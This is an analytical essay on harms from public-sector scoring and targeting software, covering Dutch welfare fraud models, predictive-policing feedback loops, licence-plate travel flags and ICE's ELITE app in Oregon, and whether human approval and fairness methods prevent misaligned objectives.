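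Rotterdam's measure was poor from the start, so Goodhart's law, which describes how a good measure fails under pressure, explains only part of what happened there. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

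### An incomplete objective

Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only some of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several things but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Its example is a video site that measures advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not the diversity of its content or the well-being of its community. The same reasoning would apply to a hypothetical welfare office.

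Suppose the office cares equally about money recovered, frauds found, prompt payment and public trust, each scored in points. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, and each extra point takes more resources than the last. The software is set to raise only the first two scores.

| Stage | Money recovered | Frauds found | Prompt payment | Public trust | Measured total | True total |
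|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the software helps, because the office had been neglecting fraud. After the midpoint, each further gain in the measured total does more harm than good, and the office ends up worse off than when it started. The measured total rises throughout, so anyone watching only that number would think the software was succeeding the whole time.

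In this example the losses stop when payment and trust reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, that the true total can fall below any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

- The designer always prefers more of each good, but resources are limited.
- Pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, if each good matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there is.
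- At least one good missing from the objective can fall very far.
- The machine raises the measured total as far as it can, and nobody changes its objective.

Dropping the last assumption helps. The paper shows that improvement is guaranteed if people regularly revise the objective to cover what currently matters most, and the machine works slowly and wastes nothing. Another solution is to stop the machine from affecting the goods its objective leaves out, though by the paper's own account this is hard in practice.

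A fraud score fits this model imperfectly because it only ranks people. The agency is what pushes for more cases, by lowering the threshold or ordering more investigations. But the paper uses "misalignment" to mean the gap between what a designer specifies and what the designer wants.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A score can be right about most people but wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a city has 100,000 benefit recipients, 2 per cent of whom are cheating, and its score flags 80 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 1,600 cheats and 4,900 people who are not cheating.

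- Cheats flagged: 2,000 × 0.80 = 1,600
- Honest people flagged: 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,600 ÷ 6,500, or about 25 per cent

Three out of four flagged people have done nothing wrong, because the base rate, the share of cheats in the population, is low. There are 49 honest people for every cheat, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest people produces more flags than catching most of the cheats. For half of its flags to be correct, the city would have to cut its false positive rate from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

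The score in this example is still useful, because it finds cheats about twelve times as often as random checks, which would find one 2 per cent of the time. A score only 50 per cent better than chance, like Rotterdam's, would raise that rate to 3 per cent. Whether catching 1,600 cheats justifies 4,900 unnecessary investigations depends on what an investigation involves. A request for one more bank statement is a nuisance, whereas Michigan's MiDAS turned its flags directly into accusations of fraud.

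### Evidence that the score produces

Each investigation or patrol creates new records, which can become the data for the next score. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police happen to have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Each week they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and it finds 10 offences, as it would have in either district. After a year the records show 580 offences in the first district and 40 in the second, so the first appears to have 94 per cent of the crime. The police could not discover the mistake from these records, because no patrol ever visited the second district.

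Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a less crude rule using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. A district with 60 per cent of the balls therefore gets about 60 per cent of the visits, and the other district gets the rest.

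If crime is equal in both districts, the model does not correct towards an equal split of patrols. The long-run split is random and depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so if the urn starts with 60 balls for the first district and 40 for the second, the first district ends up with 60 per cent of patrols on average. The result is worse if crime differs. Suppose officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other. A fair division would send about 52 per cent of patrols to the second district, but in the long run the model sends all of them there, because the district with slightly more crime gains balls faster, which leads to more visits and still more balls.

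Residents also report crimes themselves, wherever the police are. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. They tested this in simulations using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. A fair division between the two areas with the most recorded incidents would have sent 56.7 per cent of officers to the first. When the model counted only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every officer there. Giving residents' reports equal weight brought the share closer to 56.7 per cent, but not all the way. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, also failed to settle on the fair division.

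Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the data. If police go to a district 90 per cent of the time, the system should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. But Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate, and they warn that the fix may fail otherwise. Their results also come from a model, not from the records of a police force that used such a system.

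### Childcare benefits and Rotterdam

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a partly self-learning "risk classification model" for the childcare benefit they run. It was meant to identify applicants who were more likely to submit inaccurate applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

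The model, which used income and whether an applicant was a Dutch national, does not seem to be to blame for all of this. Lighthouse Reports says that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, and that officials also selected parents in other ways. A model can affect who is investigated without affecting how harshly officials treat them. Amnesty International says the childcare scheme inherited a system of severe enforcement and penalties for benefits.

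The evidence from Rotterdam is better because Lighthouse Reports could run the model. To test the effect of gender, its reporters made two copies of the training data, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman, and compared the risk scores. They repeated this for the other features. The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents, people with money problems or addictions, and people who spoke poor Dutch. A financially struggling mother was among the profiles with the highest scores.

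This shows what raised the score, but not whether the higher score was accurate. The reporters had no data on the model's accuracy for each group, and they could test it only on the training data, which did not represent all recipients. Accuracy may not be a sufficient legal defence anyway. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

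The model's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the script. The city suspended the model in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove, but the account published by the Pulitzer Center credits external auditors.

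### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its caseworkers already screened welfare applications and sent doubtful ones to investigators, but by the city's figures more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year.

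The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used only 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which wanted the project stopped. In 2022 the council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and argued that using an algorithm on all of them was therefore disproportionate.

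Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts check the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
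| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. All four are reasonable definitions of fairness, but no adjustment can satisfy all four if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to share the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

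To meet that standard, the city changed how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Before this change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Afterward, the gap almost disappeared.

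According to the Pulitzer Center, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. It was again biased, but in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city official responsible ended the pilot that November, after spending had reached roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

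Different base rates probably explain the excess flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the population they screened, so a threshold based on the training data would be too low. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but nobody seems to have found the cause of the reversed bias. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, as happened in Amsterdam despite its tests.

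After dropping the model, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its tests had shown that they were biased too, against women and Dutch nationals, so the process was still unfair.

### "Suspicious" journeys

Police in the United States have begun to use travel patterns the way Dutch cities used welfare files. Roadside cameras read number plates and record where each car has been. Police have long used the cameras to look for particular cars, such as stolen ones. Software can now also search the records for journeys that look suspicious, so a driver can come to police attention even if no one has reported a crime.

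*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025, after she had left New Orleans, saying she had been in the left lane too long. He questioned her about her journey and asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. By her account, he then told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns" and let her see a map of where cameras had recorded her. He had thought she was lying because the system had no record of her in New Orleans. Like the VA's contract tool, he had treated missing data as a reason for suspicion.

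Stanley describes this as a pretextual stop, in which police use a minor or invented traffic offence to hide the real reason for stopping someone. Some of the other cases in the report had worse consequences:

- A local officer, acting for the Border Patrol, stopped a driver for a furniture-moving company who had come from South Carolina. A search found nothing illegal, but police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which they seized.
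- A Texas officer stopped a man named Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, for drifting out of his lane. Dashcam footage showed that he hadn't, and the officer later admitted it. A federal intelligence centre had alerted local police because Schott had driven from Houston to a small town and back the next day. Schott sued, and a jury sided with him.

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (PBS, 2025), based on an Associated Press investigation, says that the Border Patrol's algorithm considers where cars came from, where they were going and which route they took. *Border Patrol's monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* (Biometric Update) lists back roads, rental cars and quick return trips near the border among the features that attract attention. Smugglers make such journeys, but so do salespeople and removal firms.

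The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance, and we can't tell from a handful of cases how often the software is wrong. Knowles's account also doesn't make clear which system the officer used. Flock Safety, a large supplier of the cameras, says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025, though that figure also includes ordinary searches for known cars. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the ACLU's claim that less than 1 per cent of scanned vehicles have any link to wrongdoing. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, and the software had the same error rates as the imaginary welfare score, only about 14 per cent of its flags would be correct.

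Pretextual stops also make the software harder to correct. If the official reason for a stop is drifting out of a lane, the officer may leave the software's flag out of the paperwork, and then nobody can count how many flags led to nothing.

### Was the objective misaligned?

The argument for calling these scores misaligned is strong. Rotterdam wanted to find fraud, but its model learned to find people who resembled those investigators had caught before. The model also fits DeepMind's narrow definition, as the biased lending system did. Its designers wrote a script to look for this kind of bias, which suggests that they didn't want it. As long as nobody knew about the defects, misalignment is the right word on either reading.

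It becomes less adequate once officials know a score is flawed. Rotterdam evaluated its model, learned that it was little better than chance, and still used it to select people, although it is unclear exactly when the evaluation took place. The fraud scorecard, an older Dutch system, used crude risk factors such as gender, education and neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that after the scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, several municipalities kept using other software that contained the same calculation. Some may not have realised this, but the reporters also obtained internal emails about the scorecard's ethics and legality, so at least some officials had considered the problem.

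A score that is misaligned with the aim of finding fraud remains misaligned if officials learn about the problem and keep using the score. But the harm then also depends on their decision to continue, which the word "misalignment" doesn't describe. On the broad reading, the case may be both misalignment and misuse, if knowing acceptance is enough for misuse.

| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
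|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, defects unknown | No | Authorised use, probably discriminatory | Yes | Correct the aims | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Score kept despite known defects | Accepted | Authorised use, possibly unlawful | Yes, but tolerated | Correct the aims, if officials agree | Misalignment, in part | Misalignment, and misuse if acceptance is enough |
| Amsterdam pilot | No | Authorised use | Yes | Correct the aims; attempted without success | Misalignment | Misalignment |
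| Number-plate stops | Stops deliberate; harm to the innocent perhaps accepted | Supplier approves; invented offences unlawful | Not shown | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if acceptance is enough |

The table leaves out the childcare scandal because the model's part in it is uncertain.

To "correct the aims" is also harder than it sounds. The obvious way to learn who commits fraud is to investigate people at random. If 2 per cent are cheating, a random sample of 1,000 would subject about 980 honest people to an investigation in order to find about 20 cheats. Without such a sample, engineers can only adjust the data they have, as Amsterdam did. Engineers cannot decide for a city whether better labels are worth that intrusion.

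The number-plate stops fit the misalignment argument least well. Flock has advertised software that finds suspicious patterns of travel, and police use such software for that purpose, so the supplier and the user want the same thing. The flags may often be wrong, but nobody has published evidence that the software does something other than what the police asked for. The officer who stopped Schott made up a traffic offence, which he could have done whatever the software's objective.

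## Arrest quotas and targeting software

The Dutch fraud scores had a poor stand-in measure built into them, but an agency can also pursue one that none of its software contains, such as a daily number of arrests. One example is the immigration arrests around Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025, which are unusually well documented because a lawsuit required officers to explain under oath how they chose where to go and whom to stop.

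Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people, made the arrests. *New Data on PNW Immigration Enforcement Reveal Powerful Surge in Late 2025* (2026), an analysis of ICE's own arrest forms by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, shows that Oregon had fewer than 100 arrests a month until September 2025, but more than 400 in each of October and November. The forms cover most immigration arrests. DHS had also sent agents to Portland from around the country, so the rise doesn't show how much any piece of software contributed.

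### What ELITE does

ELITE is an app that the data company Palantir makes for ICE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony, describes a map that shows potential deportation targets. An officer can open a dossier on each person, which includes a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for the person's current address. The officer can also search by area instead of by name, to find places where many potential targets seem to live. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

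ICE officers described the app in court in December 2025, possibly for the first time. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that one officer called it "kind of like Google Maps" and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". Testimony established that this phrase could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including lawful immigrants who had since become citizens.

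A high score therefore means that someone probably lives at an address. It doesn't show whether ICE can legally deport them. Suppose the map shows 50 people at an apartment complex, all with a score of 80, and that addresses with this score are right 80 per cent of the time. About 40 of the 50 would still live there. If half of those 40 are citizens or otherwise entitled to stay, officers who came for 50 deportable people would find about 20.

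The share of ELITE's leads that are wrong is unknown. One officer testified that the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", which could mean that one in five is wrong or four in five. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* (2026), a commentary hostile to the administration, reports that even officers who relied on the app did not know what sources it used.

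### From 3,000 arrests a day to eight

Stephen Miller, President Trump's homeland security adviser, has publicly said the administration's national target is 3,000 arrests a day. Officials had earlier set lower targets. In January 2025 they told each ICE field office to make 75 arrests a day, with managers "held accountable" for falling short, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas*, which cites the Washington Post. The next month, two senior ICE officials were reportedly reassigned because arrests and deportations were too slow.

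In Oregon, an officer identified in the court record as J.B. testified that his team had a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. DHS has denied that it sets arrest quotas, and its lawyer objected when opposing counsel used the word "quota". According to Techdirt, the judge overruled the objection. The consequences of missing the target matter more than what it is called, but it isn't known whether J.B.'s team would have faced any. It is also unclear whether the target of eight was a local share of Miller's 3,000.

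Reaching 3,000 arrests a day would take 375 teams making eight each. The forms record 1,174 arrests in Oregon from October to December, or about 13 a day, while two teams meeting the target daily would have made 16. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a record of the court's orders and filings, mentions an "Arrest Team 7", so there were probably more than two teams. If several worked throughout the quarter, they must have missed the target on most days. Places where they could make many arrests in one morning would have been very attractive to them.

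### The white van in Woodburn

Woodburn is a mostly Latino farming community south of Portland. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy* describes testimony in which J.B. and a second officer, D.R., explained how they had used ELITE and other apps to pick out neighbourhoods and people there.

On 30 October, a team went to an apartment complex on the basis of "intelligence" from the Portland field office. In a group chat, one officer called the place "target rich", meaning several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who looked them up in a database. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a list of targets, and followed it without first checking that the man was the owner. The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking,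 a claim the judge called unfounded and pretextual.

One officer photographed a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. The judge noted that a photo search could only suggest possible matches, and that identifying her would have required fingerprints.

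ICE detained her anyway and took her that day to a facility in Tacoma, Washington, more than 100 miles away. Her lawyers petitioned for her release the same day, and ICE had let her go by 3 November, before the judge ruled. Bartholomew (2025), in *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*, reports that ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers in the raid and that immigration lawyers could reach only five of them. All five detentions were unlawful, and all five people were released. Five cases can't show how the others would have ended, but they suggest that more of the detentions may have been unlawful.

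### What the judge found and ordered

Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe both that the person is in the country unlawfully and that the person is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, M-J-M-A and a man whom ICE had arrested on his way home from work argued that officers in Oregon routinely ignored the second condition (summarised by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

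Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled for the plaintiffs on 4 February 2026 and gave his reasons on 27 February. He wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed agricultural workers lived. Courthouse News' *ICE blocked from warrantless arrests in Oregon* quotes his finding that officers "copy and paste language" into their reports instead of recording facts about the particular person.

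His order forbids warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also report every 30 days on any such arrests and the facts behind them. The order is a preliminary injunction, which means the judge thinks the plaintiffs will probably win but has not yet decided the case. The government appealed in April and again in July, and by early November the docket showed no decision on either appeal.

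On 2 November Kasubhai ruled that ICE had disobeyed the injunction, as OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026) reports. An officer, J.G., had admitted in court that he falsely wrote in an arrest form that he had known a man's immigration status before stopping him. The judge concluded that J.G. had "lied in an official record". The government had acknowledged 13 arrests without a proper warrant between February and August, but Kasubhai found that there had been "significantly more". ICE must now hand over the documents for all its Oregon arrests, and body-camera footage of those from 1 September onwards.

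The ruling also weakens some of the evidence about the operation. Kasubhai said J.G.'s lie cast doubt on every such form that ICE officers had completed in Oregon, including those the UW Center for Human Rights counted. An invented story on a form need not make a count of arrests wrong, but one form placed an Oregon arrest in California. Some of J.B.'s data is also missing, which could matter a good deal because J.B. is the officer who testified about both ELITE and the order to make eight arrests a day. In September the judge allowed questioning of anyone who knew about the loss or about attempts to recover the data.

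### The government's case

Dinan (2026) reports that the Trump administration insists officers should arrest people who are in the country illegally when they find them. This includes collateral arrests, in which officers looking for one person come across another and arrest them too. The Biden administration had largely ruled these out. If the Trump administration is right, a housing complex where many deportable people live is an efficient place to enforce the law, and a daily arrest target is ordinary management.

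ICE denies having a policy or pattern of unlawful arrests, and described the plaintiffs' experiences as unfortunate individual cases. Its lawyers also relied on a January 2026 memo by Todd Lyons, the agency's acting director, which told officers to assess and record the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. They later denied the plaintiffs' claim that ICE had made hundreds of warrantless arrests after the injunction.

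The department's account of ELITE came from its own officers, who described the app as a source of leads that offers probabilities, not certainty. In their description, the app only suggests where to look and people decide what to do, which is a common argument for calling such tools low-risk. Biometric Update describes it as closer to "population level sorting", in which software narrows the search and officers then make quick decisions on incomplete information.

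The officers' description of ELITE is consistent with the evidence. M-J-M-A's arrest was probably unlawful because of something officers failed to do after they reached Woodburn. The rest of the government's case is weaker. The law lets officers arrest people they happen to come across, but it requires a judgment about each person, and Kasubhai found that officers asked too few questions to make one. The Lyons memo came three months after the raid. In May, a judge in Washington, DC, held that the memo defined escape risk improperly and did not require officers to consider a person's ties to the community, according to Executive Functions' *Immigration & Visa Policy*. It is also odd that so many of the reports used nearly the same words if the Oregon arrests were isolated errors.

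### The count outside the software

ELITE may have worked correctly in Woodburn. If an officer searches for places where many people with an immigration nexus live, and the map shows a complex where many do, the app has returned a correct result. But the agency was counting arrests, and an arrest adds to the day's total even if it is unlawful, officers have the wrong person, or a judge orders that person's release a month later.

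Suppose a hypothetical team has eight hours and a target of eight arrests. Finding a named person for whom it has a warrant takes four hours, so it can make two such arrests. Stopping cars outside a crowded complex takes an hour per arrest, so it can make eight, of which we assume four are unlawful.

| Method | Arrests counted | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people with warrants | 2 | 2 | 0 |
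| Cars outside the complex | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Only the second method meets the target. Someone who cared only about the number of lawful arrests might also prefer it, because it produces four instead of two. Someone who thought an unlawful arrest does at least as much harm as a lawful one does good would prefer the first. The daily total doesn't account for this tradeoff, and a team that follows it will stop cars.

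The number of arrests is a proxy metric, like the fraud labels that Rotterdam's engineers used to train their model. ICE's managers set this proxy as a target for staff instead of training a model on it, so an auditor who tested only the app could find good addresses and a working map and still miss the problem.

The software still matters. Agents testified that they could go from reading a number plate to making an arrest in as little as ten minutes, and a target of eight arrests a day is more realistic when the next candidate is so easy to find. But police quotas are much older than such apps, and courts have long criticised the incentives quotas create. Kasubhai also found that officers chose Woodburn because many agricultural workers lived there, which they could have learned about a farming town without an app. It is unclear how many of the arrests would have happened without ELITE.

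### Which category fits

Whether the harm is intended depends on what counts as the harm. Every arrest deliberately takes away someone's liberty, which the government regards as lawful enforcement. If the harm is an unlawful arrest, the evidence from October 2025 suggests indifference more than intent. After the February injunction, ICE as an institution could no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

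| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Woodburn with ELITE | Arrests deliberate; unlawful ones perhaps accepted | App made for this purpose; arrests probably unlawful | Not shown | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if acceptance is enough |
| Face scan of M-J-M-A | Not shown | Authorised use | Arguable, since two searches gave two people | Better matching, in small part | Unclear | Misalignment, in part |
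| Arrests after the injunction | Accepted | Against a court order | Not shown | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if acceptance is enough |

The last row is only partly about AI. Officers used number-plate readers in at least two of the arrests discussed at the September hearing, but there is no public evidence on whether they used ELITE.

A wrong address would count as a departure on the broad reading, because ICE presumably wants correct addresses. Under DeepMind's scheme it would more likely be a mistake, since the fault is in the records. But nobody has shown that a wrong address led to M-J-M-A's arrest. DeepMind's category of structural risks doesn't fit well either, because whoever ordered eight arrests a day could have withdrawn the order.

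### What a better-aligned tool would have changed

The effect of better alignment depends largely on whom the tool is aligned with. A version of ELITE that served its officers better would have more accurate addresses and find crowded places faster. It would spare some people a visit meant for a previous tenant, but also help a team reach its eight arrests sooner.

A version built around the law could leave out citizens and everyone else entitled to stay. This would be an improvement, and it might have removed many people from the map, if the government's records are good enough to identify them. But officers still would not have known who was in the white van. To find out, they could have used their existing tools more carefully. A month earlier in Puyallup, Washington, officers also started from a number plate, but according to their arrest form, they compared the driver with a photograph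 of the registered owner before stopping the vehicle.

ELITE's address score also matters to the legal test that officers ignored, because the more certain ICE is of where someone lives, the easier it is to come back with a warrant. A high score is therefore some evidence against the need for an immediate arrest. A redesigned app could remind officers of this, or prevent them from closing a case until they had recorded why they expected the person to flee. But ICE's forms already had room for such reasons, and officers filled it with boilerplate about being unaware of any community ties.

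Officers could also find people to detain without a map. In June 2026, four months after the injunction, ICE detained a 56-year-old man outside a Walmart in Albany, Oregon. Kasubhai later found that the officers had no valid warrant and no legal basis for detaining him. *Federal Judge Rules ICE Arrest of Albany Man at Walmart Unlawful*, from the small local outlet Focal News, reports testimony that officers had been checking number plates at stores with "no rhyme or reason".

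## What human approval adds

ICE officers defended ELITE by saying that the app suggests where to look and people decide what to do. Many agencies defend their automated systems in the same way, arguing that if an official has to approve each result, the decision belongs to the official and the software only helped to prepare it. Whether this is true depends on what the official does before approving.

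Human approval also makes a harm harder to classify. Harm counts as misuse if a person had a bad aim, and as misalignment, in the usual sense, if the system had a wrong one. But when software proposes an action and a person approves it, serious harm can happen even if the person meant well and the system had the right aim.

### Each side relying on the other

The imaginary welfare score described earlier catches 80 per cent of cheats, yet three out of four people it flags have done nothing wrong. Suppose its engineers know this and accept it because a caseworker will review every flag. The agency tells the caseworker, correctly, that the score catches 80 per cent of cheats. The caseworker takes this to mean 80 per cent of the flagged people are cheats, and stops their benefits unless the file clearly shows otherwise.

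The score flags 4,900 honest people. If the caseworker clears half of them after checking their files, the other 2,450 lose their benefits. The score worked as designed, and nobody intended harm. The caseworker assumed the engineers had made few errors, although the engineers were relying on the caseworker to catch them.

Approval does nothing about the opposite error. The caseworker sees only flagged files, so the 400 cheats whom the score missed go unnoticed.

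### The US rule on "high-impact" AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies how to use AI and requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency action that significantly affects, for example, people's civil liberties, safety or access to government services (definition quoted in Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). The safeguards include an assessment of the system's likely effects, training for staff who use it, and a way for affected people to appeal, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

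The memorandum presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output isn't a principal basis for its action. Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, explains how human review can support that rebuttal. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, the official's own judgment justifies the decision. This argument is reasonable, because a judge who checks a clerk's draft against the evidence has decided the case even if the judge doesn't change a word.

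DHS, the department that ICE belongs to, has cited human review to classify several presumptively high-impact tools as not high-impact. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, gives ELITE as one example and a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril as another. The tower's software checks camera images of the border for anything that is likely to be a person. DHS says that the software "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise appears. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

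The two sides are describing different decisions. An alert is clearly a principal basis for sending agents to a particular place. It is a weaker basis for an arrest, since agents can see and question the person once they arrive. But the decision to send agents matters too, because an encounter with armed agents can have a significant effect on someone even without an arrest. The definition also says "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so an alert can still count when an agent's own judgment is also involved.

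Froude also argues that people can't review an output independently because they can't unsee it. By that reasoning, an officer couldn't independently check a neighbour's tip after hearing it, but an officer can still find out whether the tip is true.

Kupor's test is more practical because it depends on what actually justified the decision. An output can be a principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result", and a use remains high-impact if officials ratify outputs without looking at the underlying record. Kupor's memo covers hiring, not border enforcement. But if DHS had to meet the same test, it would need records of what its agents checked, not just a general statement that a human reviews the output.

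The exemption also lets an agency avoid training and impact assessments by determining that its reviewers exercise independent judgment, even though both could help show whether those reviewers catch errors.

### Do officials defer to machines?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is a common explanation for failures of human review, but the evidence that officials defer to machines in particular is mixed.

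In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than an equivalent prediction from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the participants in the largest were civil servants. None of the experiments found that people followed the algorithm more.

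This doesn't show that officials check algorithms properly, because someone can trust a machine and an expert equally but still trust both too much. The second experiment found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from a machine or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which was recent at the time, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, they might become less cautious as memories of the scandal fade.

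Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable by promising a check that doesn't work. Green proposes that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that there is evidence their planned form of oversight works. Under M-25-21, by contrast, an agency can cite its human reviewers as a reason to skip safeguards.

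The Dutch experiments count against the idea that officials defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. But they compared a single prediction from an algorithm with a single prediction from an expert. Unlike an expert, an algorithm can produce 6,500 predictions in an afternoon, and an official who would question one doubtful prediction may not have time to question thousands.

### Vague goals and obedient machines

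Software can also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report die rolls. A reported 1 earned one cent, a 6 earned six cents, and each person reported ten rolls, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it. The researchers ran the experiment first with 597 people and then with 801 others, who could choose whether to delegate. The results were very similar:

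| How participants gave the reports | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Say which number the program should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

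People who lie through explicit rules have to write down the lie, whereas a dial lets them ask for profit without specifying how the program should get it. The 15 per cent figure exaggerates the dishonesty, though, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and someone choosing at random would pick it about 14 per cent of the time. The main findings held when the analysis used the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the classification alone doesn't explain the effect.

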